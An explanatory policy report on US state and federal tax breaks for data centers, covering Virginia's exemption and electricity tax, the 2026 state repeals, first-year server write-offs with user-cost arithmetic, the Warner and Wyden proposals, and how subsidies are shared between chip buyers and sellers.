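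A dispute over the tax exemption for data centers kept Virginia's legislature from passing a budget in its regular session of 2026. The eventual compromise kept the exemption and taxed data centers' electricity use instead. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 through June 2028. *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026) calls it the first statewide tax of its kind in the country.

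A 100-megawatt data center running at full power all year would owe about $9.6 million. The state will refund anything it collects above $600 million a year, so the tax can recover less than a third of what the exemption waived in fiscal 2025. One advantage for the state is that the tax falls on existing data centers, which can't easily leave. New projects still pay no sales tax on their servers.

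Ohio's data center tax exemptions also cost more than forecast, at $1.6 billion compared with a projected $136 million, according to *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026).

Hong reports that Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, found at least 14 states that don't disclose how much revenue they lose to data center tax breaks. Illinois stopped publishing an annual figure in fiscal 2023, even though the number of projects with the exemption rose from six in 2020 to 27 in 2024. Virginia has required every participating operator to report yearly since 2022, but officials don't check the figures. Before 2022, some data centers reported only the minimum investment they had promised, so the cost figures for those years are probably too low.

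### Whether exemptions decide where data centers go

Defenders of Virginia's exemption rely most on a 2019 JLARC estimate that it induced up to 90% of the economic activity at the data centers that used it. If that is right, nearly all of those data centers would have gone elsewhere without the exemption.

JLARC based the estimate on the size of the tax break, not on observations of companies choosing between sites. It calculated that the tax waived from fiscal 2010 to 2017, about $400 million, equaled 21% of the data centers' estimated operating costs over 20 years. It then looked up that percentage on a scale devised by Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, which relates the size of an incentive to its likely but-for share (the share of investment that would not have happened without it).

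The answer depends heavily on which costs are counted. If $400 million is 21% of operating costs, those costs were about $1.9 billion. Yet the same data centers had reported around $11.6 billion of investment, so the calculation seems to leave out most of the spending on buildings and hardware. Elsewhere in its study, JLARC put the exemption at $33 per $1,000 of capital investment, or 3.3%, which would be much lower on the scale.

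Bartik (2018), in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies and concluded that a typical incentive is decisive for between 2% and 25% of the firms that receive it. He thought many of the studies overestimated this share. His range covers all kinds of businesses, and data centers may respond more than most because they buy so much equipment and can often serve customers from another state. The true share for Virginia could well be above 25%, but JLARC's method gives little reason to think it is close to 90%.

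JLARC's second study, in 2024, gives a different 90% figure, the share of Virginia's data center industry that uses the exemption. This figure doesn't measure how many data centers would have come without it. Company representatives, who have an obvious interest in keeping the exemption, told JLARC that it was an important factor in choosing a site, and all of them said that letting it expire would hurt the state. In 2019 they made the narrower claim that the exemption tipped the balance between sites with similar costs. That claim is easy to believe, and it is consistent with either a modest or a high but-for share.

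When it calculates whether the exemption pays for itself, the Virginia Department of Taxation still assumes that 90% of the investment would not have come without it. The department projected that the data centers would bring the state and its localities $5.3 billion over five years, while the exemption would waive another $3.2 billion in sales tax. Without the exemption, it assumed, the other 10% of the investment would still have come and paid tax in full, for a total of about $858 million.

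The same arithmetic works for other shares:

- At a but-for share of 90%, Virginia collects $5.3 billion with the exemption and $0.9 billion without it.
- At 38%, it collects about the same either way.
- At 25%, the top of Bartik's range, it collects $5.3 billion with the exemption and $6.4 billion without it.

So the exemption raises revenue only if more than about 38% of the investment would not have happened without it. Even this estimate is generous to the exemption, because the projection leaves out local incentives and counts existing jobs as ones the state might otherwise lose. The department's own estimate of the gain is only $1.3 billion, because it subtracts the waived tax as if Virginia had paid it out in cash. JLARC did the same in 2019 when it calculated that the exemption returned 72 cents of state revenue per dollar.

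Two recent studies of data centers use stronger methods, but neither tests the tax breaks directly. For Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, Dany Bahar and Greg Wright gathered data on about 1,500 facilities and compared places where companies built data centers with places where they announced and then canceled them. A typical county gained roughly 100–200 jobs. In counties with hyperscale data centers, state incentives came to about 2% of construction investment, and Bahar and Wright conclude that power, land and fiber-optic cable determine where companies build them. In counties with colocation data centers, incentives came to 62% of construction investment, so they may matter more there.

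The 2% figure is suggestive, but a small incentive can still decide between two otherwise equal sites. To measure this effect, researchers would need to compare similar places whose tax rules changed at different times.

*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) predicted local data center growth from pre-existing features, including proximity to long-distance fiber cables. It found lasting gains in employment and higher house and electricity prices. Its method relies on fiber attracting data centers, which supports Bahar and Wright's account of what drives location, but it can't show how much taxes matter once a region has fiber.

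### Bidding between states

Even if the exemption did attract 90% of Virginia's data centers, it might add almost nothing to the number in the United States. Suppose a company plans to buy $1 billion of servers and finds Virginia and Ohio equally attractive. If only Virginia waives its 6% sales tax, Virginia gets the data center because of the exemption. If Ohio copies the exemption, the company still builds one data center, and whichever state gets it gives up $60 million in tax revenue.

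North Carolina won a $750 million Google data center in 2007 and a $1 billion Apple one in 2009. Virginia broadened its tax exemption for data centers in 2010, partly to compete. It had been the seventh state to adopt such an exemption, and by 2019, 28 states had one. Each state had a good reason to offer an exemption, since an operator could save millions by building in a neighboring state that had one, but the advantage shrank as more states did the same.

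Research on other industries supports the same conclusion. *Welcome the Plants, Question the Abatements* (Hill, 2026) cites an estimate that competition between governments transferred about $40 billion to firms and produced about $13 billion in gains. Hill wrote the paper as a summer intern at the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank. The paper is a draft with no county estimates of its own, so it adds no new evidence on data centers.

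The industry usually argues that a state that cuts back its exemption alone will lose projects. In Texas, a lobbyist for the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told senators that repeal could end the state's rise as the top market. But the threat to leave weakens as more states reconsider their exemptions. According to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, Virginia's Senate Democrats judged that this gave them leverage to demand more revenue.

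If every state repealed its exemption, companies could still avoid the tax by building data centers abroad. Most rich countries have a value-added tax, which businesses pay on their purchases and then get back, so only the final customer bears the tax. A US state that taxes servers therefore adds a cost that data centers in countries such as France or Japan don't have. Walczak points out that this problem is unique to American sales taxes.

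The argument is stronger for data centers that train models, which can be far from users, than for those that run services that have to respond instantly or store data that customers want kept in the country. Electricity prices, political risk and access to American chips also differ abroad, and any of these could matter more than a 6% tax. Ending the exemptions nationally would probably push some projects abroad, but far fewer than a single state would lose by acting alone.

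### Tax holidays and cheap power abroad

India's budget of February 2026 offered a tax holiday until 2047 to foreign companies that sell cloud services worldwide from data centers in India. Without it, such a company might worry that running servers in India would expose its worldwide cloud profits to Indian tax. The company must sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller, whose profits remain taxable.

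India also collects tax from the business that runs the data center. If that business belongs to the same group as the foreign cloud company, it can declare a profit of 15% of its costs and avoid a dispute over the right figure. A subsidiary with $100 million of costs would pay tax on $15 million. The tax holiday costs India little if it attracts new data centers, because India would not have collected most of the revenue it gives up if the servers had stayed elsewhere. It costs more if the companies would have come anyway, and still more if Indonesia or Malaysia matches the offer.

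Local governments in China compete for data centers by offering cheap electricity. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips. Data centers with foreign chips didn't qualify. After Beijing discouraged Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's chips, the companies had complained about their costs, because the domestic alternatives needed some 30–50% more electricity to do the same work.

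The discount more than makes up for the higher electricity cost of using Chinese chips. A data center that would spend $100 on electricity with Nvidia chips would spend $130–150 with Chinese ones, or $65–75 after a 50% discount. The discount doesn't make up for having to buy more chips to get the same computing power. The provinces are competing with one another for data centers, as American states do, but their discounts also help create a market for China's chipmakers.

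### The repeals of 2026

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities counted at least 25 US states that considered bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict tax breaks for data centers. Such bills passed in eight states, and only Maine repealed all of its data center tax breaks.

Several of the new laws stop short of full repeal. Maine's applies only to data centers that begin operating on or after August 1, 2026, and Nebraska ended an exemption for equipment made in the state for use elsewhere, according to Thomson Reuters. *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives* (Plautz, 2026) reported that Washington stopped exempting replacement and refurbished servers on July 1. Arizona's governor wanted to abolish the state's exemption, but the law that passed only suspends it until June 2029, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

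By taxing replacement servers but not the first set, as Washington does, a state can still compete for new data centers and then collect tax once they are built and expensive to move. The risk is that companies may take the later tax into account when they choose a site. JLARC found that they usually consider costs over 15 to 20 years, which would include several rounds of replacements. JLARC suggested a similar approach for Virginia, with a partial exemption after 2035, on the grounds that most of the economic benefit comes during construction.

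Some governors restricted data center incentives without new laws. According to Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026), Ohio Governor Mike DeWine announced on May 27 that the state would stop considering new applications for its tax exemption after that month's meeting while it studied the industry's growth. The exemption remains in Ohio law, although some reports called the change a repeal. The governors of Illinois and Massachusetts also paused their programs, and Nebraska's governor kept data centers out of the state's main business incentive.

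The proposals in other states have not become law. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break* described repeal efforts in Michigan, which created its exemption only in 2024, and in Georgia, where Robinson puts the cost at $2.5 billion in 2026. Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, wants to end the state's remaining exemption in the 2027–29 budget, but the legislature would have to agree.

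These changes may eventually supply the evidence that Bartik said was missing, because similar states now have different rules. It is too early to tell whether data centers are avoiding the states that cut back.

The biggest test of repeal will be in Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott has made it one of his priorities for 2027. Joan Huffman, who chairs the state Senate's finance committee and voted for the exemption in 2013, plans to file a bill to reform or abolish it. Other senators on the committee were skeptical of the exemption in July, but it wasn't clear whether they would vote to end it.

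## First-year write-offs for servers, and what each tax break is worth

A company that builds a data center in Texas can combine the state's sales tax exemption with the immediate federal write-off for servers, which applies in every state. Two senators want to end this write-off for data centers, but one of them would keep it for green buildings. At ordinary interest rates, the write-off is worth only about half as much to a profitable buyer as the Texas exemption.

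### Five years of deductions, or one

A tax on profit normally makes a company spread the cost of a machine over several years of deductions, which accountants call depreciation. US tax law puts computers in a five-year class and allows larger deductions at the start. The deductions run into a sixth year because the standard rule treats equipment as entering use halfway through the first one. For a $1 billion cluster of AI servers and a 21% tax rate, the schedule looks like this:

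| Year | Deduction, five-year rule | Tax saved, five-year rule | Tax saved, immediate write-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200.0 million | $42.0 million | $210 million |
| 2 | $320.0 million | $67.2 million | 0 |
| 3 | $192.0 million | $40.3 million | 0 |
| 4 | $115.2 million | $24.2 million | 0 |
| 5 | $115.2 million | $24.2 million | 0 |
| 6 | $57.6 million | $12.1 million | 0 |
| Total | $1 billion | $210 million | $210 million |

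The company saves $210 million either way, but the write-off moves $168 million of the saving into the first year. This is in effect an interest-free loan from the Treasury, which the company repays through higher tax bills over the next five years. At an annual return of 8%, the loan is worth about $26 million to the company. A company that buys more servers every year takes out new loans faster than it repays the old ones, so its tax bill can stay low for as long as its spending grows.

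Congress has changed the size of the first-year deduction many times. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies could write off half the cost of equipment at once in 2017 and all of it from 2018 to 2022. The share then fell by 20 percentage points a year and would have reached zero in 2027. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 restored the full write-off with no expiry date. According to *Data Centers*, by the accounting firm CLA, the restored write-off covers equipment that a company acquires and puts into use after January 19, 2025.

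The rule isn't specific to AI. A bakery can write off an oven in the same way. In mid-2025, the Congressional Research Service found no federal tax benefit unique to data centers.

CLA lists servers, racks, networking equipment, dedicated cooling and the electrical systems that serve the computers among the items that often qualify. The building usually doesn't, and its owner has to deduct the cost over 39 years. At an 8% discount rate, those deductions have a present value of only about 33 cents per dollar spent, compared with 88 cents for servers under the five-year rule. Owners therefore have a strong reason to identify everything in the construction bill that counts as equipment. Each $100 million they can legitimately move from the building to equipment is worth about $14 million, compared with $2.6 million for the write-off on $100 million of servers.

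### The user cost formula

A write-off, a sales tax exemption and a credit reach the buyer at different times and in different forms. Economists compare them by calculating the user cost of capital, which is the yearly cost of owning a unit of equipment. It is also the rent that an owner would have to charge to break even. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson published the standard formula in 1967, and the Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) still relies on it. A simple version is:

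c = p(r + d)(1 − k − tz)/(1 − t)

- c is the user cost per year.
- p is the price of the equipment, including any sales tax.
- r is the yearly return that investors require.
- d is the share of its value that the equipment loses each year.
- k is the rate of any tax credit.
- t is the tax rate on profit.
- z is the present value of the deductions for each dollar spent.

The first part, p(r + d), is the user cost without taxes. The Congressional Research Service assumes that computers lose 27.29% of their value a year. With a required return of 8%, a $1 billion cluster has to earn about $353 million in its first year, of which $273 million replaces lost value and $80 million goes to investors. The required earnings then fall along with the value of the servers.

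The rest of the formula accounts for taxes. The numerator, 1 − k − tz, is what a dollar of equipment costs the company after credits and deductions. The formula divides this by 1 − t because the company keeps only 79 cents of each dollar the cluster earns.

For the five-year rule, z comes from the schedule above, with each year's share of the cost discounted at 8%:

z = 0.20 + 0.32/1.08 + 0.192/1.08² + 0.1152/1.08³ + 0.1152/1.08⁴ + 0.0576/1.08⁵ ≈ 0.876

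With no credit, the tax part of the formula is (1 − 0.21 × 0.876)/0.79, or about 1.033. The corporate tax therefore raises the user cost by 3.3%, to $365 million. With the write-off, z equals 1 and the numerator and denominator are both 0.79, so the tax no longer affects the user cost, which falls 3.2%, back to $353 million.

A 6.25% sales tax, the rate in Texas, raises the price p from $1 billion to $1.0625 billion. The company can deduct the sales tax as part of the cost of the servers, but the user cost still rises in proportion to the price, from $353 million to $375 million. Waiving the tax cuts the user cost by 5.9%.

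A 35% credit on servers, which OpenAI asked for in 2025, would have a much larger effect. If server buyers had to subtract the credit from their deductible cost, as chip factory owners do, the numerator would become (1 − k)(1 − tz), and the credit would cut the user cost by 35%.

| Tax break on a $1 billion cluster | User cost without it | User cost with it | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate write-off instead of five-year depreciation | $365 million | $353 million | 3.2% |
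| Waiver of a 6.25% sales tax | $375 million | $353 million | 5.9% |
| Hypothetical 35% credit on servers | $353 million | $229 million | 35% |

The last two rows assume that the company also has the write-off.

The credit would be large enough to make some wasteful purchases profitable. With a user cost of $229 million, a company could break even on a cluster that earned $229 million in its first year and 27% less each year after that. Such a cluster would earn about $840 million over its life, less than the $1 billion it cost. The Treasury would cover the shortfall and the investors' return. This problem is much smaller for a chip factory building that lasts for decades, which is a reason not to apply the factory credit's rate to equipment that wears out in a few years.

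A 2021 analysis of energy projects by the Congressional Research Service also found that a credit is worth far more than a write-off. It measured the tax rate on a project's return, where a negative rate means a subsidy. For a project financed half by debt, the rate was −16% with the full write-off and no credit. With a 30% credit and deductions that only matched the project's loss of value, it was −66%. Energy equipment lasts much longer than servers, so the ranking is more likely to apply to servers than the exact rates are.

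### How the answer changes with the assumptions

The value of the write-off depends heavily on the discount rate.

| Discount rate | z under the five-year rule | Cut in user cost from the write-off | Value on $1 billion of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.93 | 1.7% | $14 million |
| 8% | 0.88 | 3.2% | $26 million |
| 12% | 0.83 | 4.4% | $36 million |
| 16% | 0.78 | 5.4% | $45 million |

The first-year write-off would be worth as much as the Texas sales tax exemption only at a discount rate of about 18%. Few large technology companies pay close to that rate to raise money. A small cloud provider might, but it may not have enough profit to use the deduction right away.

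The 8% rate is a reasonable middle value. The Congressional Research Service's assumptions about debt and equity imply a corporate rate of about 7.7%, including inflation. Strictly, the r next to d should exclude inflation, which would lower the user cost in dollars but not the percentage cuts.

The write-off's value depends slightly on when deductions arrive within the year. The calculation above assumes the first deduction arrives on the day of purchase. The Congressional Research Service's version spreads deductions smoothly from that day on, which gives a z of about 0.86 and raises the write-off's value from 3.2% to 3.7% of user cost.

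Changing d has no effect on the percentages, because the user cost is proportional to r + d both with and without the tax break. This matters because the 27.29% figure comes from a study that Charles Hulten and Frank Wykoff published in 1981, and it may not fit AI servers. If they lose 40% of their value a year, the user cost of the cluster is $480 million instead of $353 million, and the write-off still cuts it by about 3%.

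A deduction is worth more when the tax rate is higher. Before 2018, when the corporate rate was 35%, switching from the five-year rule to a full write-off would have cut the user cost by about 6%. Congress roughly halved that benefit when it reduced the rate to 21%.

The estimate for the credit depends most on the assumption that claiming it reduces a company's deduction. If Congress let companies claim a 35% credit and still deduct the whole price, the credit would cut the user cost by 44% instead of 35%. If the deduction were still reduced but the cash arrived a year after the purchase, as it can for chip factories, the cut would be about 32%.

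The 2025 law reduced the cost of factory buildings much more than the cost of servers. It let manufacturers write off new factories immediately, which the Congressional Research Service estimates reduced the user cost of corporate manufacturing buildings by 15.5%. The estimated reduction for corporate equipment, including servers, was 2.5% compared with the 40% first-year deduction that applied earlier in 2025. An immediate write-off is worth more for buildings because their owners would otherwise wait decades for most of the deductions. Chipmakers therefore got a valuable second tax break alongside the Section 48D credit.

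### Servers bought with borrowed money

Companies can also deduct the interest on money they borrow to buy servers. If the owner of the $1 billion cluster borrows $800 million at 7%, it pays $56 million of interest in the first year and saves $11.8 million in tax.

Congress limits the deduction for interest to 30% of a company's earnings, and the 2025 law loosened that limit by basing it on earnings before depreciation. From 2022 it had been based on earnings after depreciation, which was a problem for companies with a lot of equipment. If the cluster is its owner's only business and earns $400 million in its first year, before interest and depreciation, the new rule lets the owner deduct up to $120 million of interest, more than enough for the $56 million it pays. Under the old rule, writing off the whole cluster would have left no earnings, and the owner could not have deducted any of the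 interest that year. *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know*, from the accounting firm BDO, suggests that the change might make future project owners more willing to borrow. It also notes that some states have declined to follow the new federal rule.

The marginal effective tax rate measures the combined effect of write-offs and interest deductions. For a new investment that is only just worth making, it is the share of the return that goes in tax over the investment's life. The Congressional Research Service doesn't publish a separate rate for computers, but companies in its model can write them off in full, and all fully written-off assets have the same rate.

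| Corporate investment | Paid for by shareholders | Paid for with debt | Average mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully written-off assets, including computers | 7.8% | −23.3% | 1.8% |
| All equipment | 9.3% | −21.2% | 3.3% |
| Commercial buildings | 26.8% | 2.8% | 22.1% |

The 7.8% consists of taxes on dividends and capital gains, since the write-off cancels the company's own tax on an investment that only just breaks even. The rate for debt is negative because the company deducts its interest at 21% while lenders as a group pay much less tax on it. In the model, a company borrows at 6.82%, which comes to 3.4% a year after the deduction and 2% inflation. Only 30% of interest goes to lenders who owe tax on it, so lenders as a group keep 4.2% after tax and inflation. The servers therefore need to earn 3.4% for lenders to receive 4.2%, and the Treasury makes up the difference.

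US law lets companies deduct interest as well as investment, which most versions of a consumption tax would not allow. This weakens the argument that the write-off is simply neutral tax design. A server bought with shareholders' money gets roughly the treatment that supporters of neutrality want, but one bought with debt gets a subsidy even by their standard.

If servers were depreciated over five years instead of written off in the first, the Congressional Research Service's formula would give an effective tax rate of about 24% for servers paid for by shareholders and 1% for those paid for with debt. For shareholder-funded servers, losing the write-off would raise the effective tax rate from 8% to 24% but the user cost by only about 4%. The two measures differ because the effective tax rate compares tax with profit alone, and most of what a server earns goes to replacing its lost value.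 User cost is the better guide to how many servers a company will buy, so claims based only on effective tax rates tend to overstate the write-off's importance.

### Senator Warner's bill

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced S. 5054, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, on July 21. In *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), he calls for federal policy that favors efficient development over projects that impose their costs on communities and taxpayers.

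The bill would deny the immediate write-off to "any property used in an AI data center". Owners would go back to ordinary depreciation, which for servers means the five-year rule. The bill defines an AI data center as a structure, or group of structures, that houses computing and network equipment, contains at least one GPU and is at least 20% devoted to developing or operating AI.

Lautz and colleagues point out that the bill doesn't define what the 20% is a share of. The choice of measure could decide many cases, because AI servers use far more electricity per square foot than ordinary ones. A cloud data center might devote 10% of its floor space but 40% of its power to AI. A data center also keeps the write-off on everything at 19% but loses it at 20%, even on servers that have nothing to do with AI. Operators could respond by moving their AI servers into fewer buildings.

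The bill's definition of a GPU may leave another gap. It describes a circuit designed to accelerate image rendering, graphics processing and parallel computation. Google's TPUs don't render images, so on a literal reading a data center with TPUs but no GPUs might not count as an AI data center.

A data center would keep the write-off if it had a Gold or Platinum certificate under LEED, the leading US rating system for green buildings. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency could jointly accept another standard that was at least as strict. The write-off is worth about $26 million on $1 billion of servers, so an owner would gain from certification if it cost less than that. The bill's environmental aim conflicts with its aim of raising money, because it raises less as more owners certify their data centers.

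The change would apply to equipment that enters use after the bill becomes law, including new servers in old data centers. Companies replace servers often enough that the change would soon cover most of the equipment in the country's AI data centers.

The bill's separate disclosure rules would apply whether or not a data center uses the write-off. Every data center with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, except those the federal government runs for itself, would have to report each year on its monthly water and electricity use, greenhouse gas emissions and backup generators. A new data center would have to file estimates 180 days before opening. The reports would go to the state, if it chose to collect them, or to the two federal agencies, which would publish them. Companies could not use confidentiality agreements to withhold the information. An operator that failed to report would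 face a fine of up to $50,000 a day if it was negligent and up to $100,000 a day if it acted knowingly.

A year of knowing violations could bring fines of up to $36.5 million, more than the write-off is worth on $1 billion of servers. The disclosure rules may matter more than the tax change to residents who want to know how much water a project will use.

### Why the revenue fades

Lautz and colleagues estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036, before counting effects on the wider economy. It would raise about $26 billion of that in the first four years and lose money from 2034.

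For example, suppose a company buys $100 million of servers every year and Congress ends the first-year write-off. In the first year, the company deducts $20 million instead of $100 million and pays $16.8 million more tax. In the second year, it deducts $20 million for the new servers and $32 million for the old ones, so the extra tax falls to $10.1 million. The extra tax is $6.0 million in the third year, $3.6 million in the fourth and $1.2 million in the fifth. From the sixth year on, deductions for new and earlier purchases total $100 million a year, so the company pays the same tax as it did with the write-off.

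If the company's purchases grew by 20% a year, the extra revenue would grow too. If they shrank, the Treasury would collect less than it would have with the write-off, because the company would still be deducting the cost of its earlier, larger purchases. The Tax Foundation assumes that the affected investment grows by 20.5% a year through 2030 and then gradually declines toward its 2027 share of computing investment, so its estimate of the extra revenue peaks early and eventually turns negative.

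The estimate ranges from $17.5 billion to $46.6 billion, depending on how many data centers the bill would cover:

| Scenario | Green-certified | Above the 20% AI threshold | Equipment affected in 2027 | Revenue, 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 35% | $37.9 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Central | 10% | 50% | $65.0 billion | $29.9 billion |
| High | 0% | 70% | $101.1 billion | $46.6 billion |

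The true range is probably wider. All three scenarios start from the same base of about $144 billion of data center computing equipment in 2027, which is the affected equipment divided by the assumed share. Four hyperscalers alone expect $720–740 billion of capital spending in 2026. If 65% of that went on servers and networking, as at Google, and only half of those machines were in the United States, the total would be around $237 billion, before counting any other buyer. Revenue in the early years could therefore be well above the central estimate. But a reward of $26 million per $1 billion of servers might lead more than a quarter of data centers to get certified, which would push revenue below the low scenario.

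Lautz and colleagues reduce their central estimate to about $18 billion after allowing for a smaller economy. They argue that the bill raises the cost of investing, so companies build less and the government collects less in income and payroll taxes. The effect on the economy is small, at less than 0.05% of long-run output in every scenario.

### Wyden's proposal and the case for ending the write-off

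Senator Ron Wyden's staff on the Finance Committee went further in a white paper they published on August 6, 2026. Their plan would end three tax benefits for new data centers and impose a new tax on data centers' receipts.

The plan would make equipment for a new data center ineligible for the immediate write-off, with no exception for green buildings. It would also bar Opportunity Zone funds, which reduce investors' capital gains tax, from investing in new data centers. Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee argue that data centers bring few lasting jobs or other direct benefits to the low-income areas the zones are supposed to help.

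The third benefit goes to real estate investment trusts, which pay no corporate tax on the profits they distribute to shareholders. A trust that makes a profit of $100 million a year from renting out a data center can avoid $21 million a year in corporate tax by distributing it, though its shareholders owe tax on their dividends. The plan would deny this treatment to rent from new data centers. That could cost a landlord more than losing the write-off, because it would raise the total tax bill rather than change when the tax is due.

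Wyden's staff limit the plan to new construction. A company that put new servers into an existing data center would apparently keep the write-off, but would lose it under Warner's bill. This could give owners of existing sites an advantage over newcomers and encourage companies to expand old data centers instead of building new ones.

Opponents argue that the changes would do more than remove a special favor. Roundtable Weekly, a real estate trade group's newsletter, calls them discriminatory penalties because they would exclude data centers from rules that apply broadly to other investment. That criticism is fair for the write-off, which other businesses, such as a bakery, would keep, but less convincing for Opportunity Zones, which Congress created to help particular places.

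Wyden's staff think data centers need no incentive to get built, and argue that ending these benefits would not threaten the country's lead in AI. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, who opposes efforts to block data centers, also predicted that companies would build them without all the subsidies, as Leddy reported in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. The small effect on user cost supports this prediction, except for projects close to breaking even.

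For the same reason, ending the write-off would do little to make AI companies pay for the costs they impose on others. Under the plan from Wyden's staff, lasting revenue would come from the new tax on receipts, not from ending the write-off. The staff also want a higher corporate tax rate in addition to their plan. A higher rate would make the write-off more valuable to every business that kept it and widen the gap between data centers and other investments.

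Lautz and colleagues warn that both proposals could drive AI investment overseas. But equipment used mainly outside the United States doesn't qualify for the write-off, so ending it for data centers would remove an American advantage of about 3% without creating a new reward for moving. A few projects might still go abroad, because some other countries have generous write-offs of their own, but probably fewer than if every state ended its sales tax exemption.

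*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) also lists making data centers ineligible for federal tax preferences as an option, and argues that such preferences partly fund the AI boom. According to Leddy, the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group, would change depreciation rules more broadly to put AI and automation on a roughly equal footing with labor. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported Wyden's plan but asked him to get a revenue estimate from Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation. It also suggested looking for other benefits to revoke, such as the research tax credit.

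On September 17, three House Democrats introduced their own bill, the Reverse Big Ugly Tax Breaks for Data Centers Act, to rein in what *Pappas Helps Introduce New Legislation to Stop Tax Giveaways for Data Centers* (2026) calls tax giveaways. Wyden released draft legislation on October 23. The tax breaks it would remove for data centers now include research credits as well as the write-off and Opportunity Zone benefits, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The Congressional Research Service values the research credit at about 8 cents per additional dollar of qualifying research. That is roughly three times what the write-off is worth per dollar of servers.

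## How much extra hardware is built and who keeps the money

The first-year write-off cuts the yearly cost of owning a server by about 3%, and the Texas sales tax exemption cuts it by about 6%. Both figures assume that sellers don't change their prices. If chip factories are already running at full capacity, buyers with a new tax break may bid up prices until most of the savings go to the sellers. How much hardware a subsidy adds and who gains from it depend on how far supply can expand.

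### Flexible and fixed supply

Economists would show the accelerator market on a diagram with the number sold each year on the horizontal axis and the price on the vertical axis. The demand curve slopes down because companies buy fewer accelerators when the price is higher, and the supply curve slopes up because chipmakers produce more. The market settles at the price and quantity where the two curves cross.

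Suppose an accelerator costs $100 and the government gives buyers $6 toward each one. Every buyer is now willing to pay $6 more, so the demand curve moves up by $6. If the supply curve is almost flat, chipmakers sell more accelerators at about the same price. If it is almost vertical, buyers get about the same number of accelerators, the price rises to nearly $106, and the sellers keep nearly all of the subsidy.

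The slopes of the curves correspond to elasticities, which measure the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1%. Call the elasticity of supply S and the elasticity of demand D, both written as positive numbers. If the subsidy is worth s percent of the price and sellers raise their price by x percent, supply grows by S × x percent. Buyers pay s − x percent less, so demand grows by D × (s − x) percent. Supply and demand have to grow by the same amount, which gives:

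x = s × D/(S + D)

Buyers keep the rest of the subsidy, s × S/(S + D). The table applies the formula to a 6% subsidy when the elasticity of demand is 1.

| | Flexible supply (S = 5) | Tight supply (S = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the seller's price | 1% | 5% |
| Fall in what buyers pay | 5% | 1% |
| Extra accelerators sold | 5% | 1% |
| Public cost per extra $1 of accelerators | $1.20 | $6 |

The formula works reasonably well for small subsidies, such as a sales tax exemption. It is a poor guide to a 35% credit because elasticities can change along a supply or demand curve.

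Most tax breaks cover only some of the world's buyers. One state's exemption barely affects the price of a GPU, because data centers in that state buy a small part of world output. The federal write-off covers far more buyers. Suppose US companies account for half of world demand and get a 6% subsidy, supply is fixed, and demand is equally elastic everywhere. The price then rises by 3%, so US companies pay 3% less than before and foreign companies pay 3% more. The total number of accelerators stays the same, but more of them go to the United States, which a government that mainly wants computing power at home might count as a success.

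Supply is also more flexible over years than over months. When demand rises, a chipmaker can run its existing machines harder, but a new factory such as Micron's in New York takes about four and a half years to open. A lasting subsidy for servers could therefore enrich suppliers at first and help buyers later, after high profits have led chipmakers to expand. A credit for chip factories increases supply rather than demand, but only once the factories are running.

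### How strongly companies respond

The Congressional Research Service estimated that the 2025 tax law would raise business investment by 1.4%. The law cut the user cost of capital for business investment in general by 2.3%. In most studies, a 1% fall in user cost eventually raises investment by 0.3–0.7%, although a 2014 study put the figure at around 0.9%. The agency used 0.6%, the midpoint between 0.3% and 0.9%. The two ends of that range imply increases of about 0.7% and 2%.

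The Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, reached a similar answer with its own model. Brosy's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* projects that the write-off, faster deductions for research and the looser limit on interest deductions will together raise investment by 1.5% by 2035. The whole law raises it by only 1%, because extra government borrowing leaves less money for private borrowers.

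Studies that compare companies directly have found much larger effects. Zwick and Mahon (2017), in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, used tax records from more than 120,000 firms to study two periods when Congress let companies deduct part of the cost of equipment early. Early deductions help most with long-lived equipment, such as telephone lines, because companies would otherwise wait longest for the tax savings. Zwick and Mahon therefore compared industries that buy long-lived equipment with those that buy mostly short-lived equipment. The tax break raised investment in eligible equipment by 10.4% on average from 2001 to 2004 and by 16.9% from 2008 to 2010.

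The comparison works only if investment in the two groups of industries would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Zwick and Mahon checked this in several ways. The tax break had no detectable effect on buildings, which mostly didn't qualify for it. They also tested five earlier recessions as if Congress had introduced the tax break in each. They found no increase in investment in four of them, and the fifth coincided with a real investment tax credit.

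Small firms responded 95% more strongly than large ones. Firms that were short of cash or didn't pay dividends also responded more. Firms with tax losses, which would have had to wait for the benefit, didn't respond. This suggests that many companies care more about how much cash a tax break gives them this year than about its present value.

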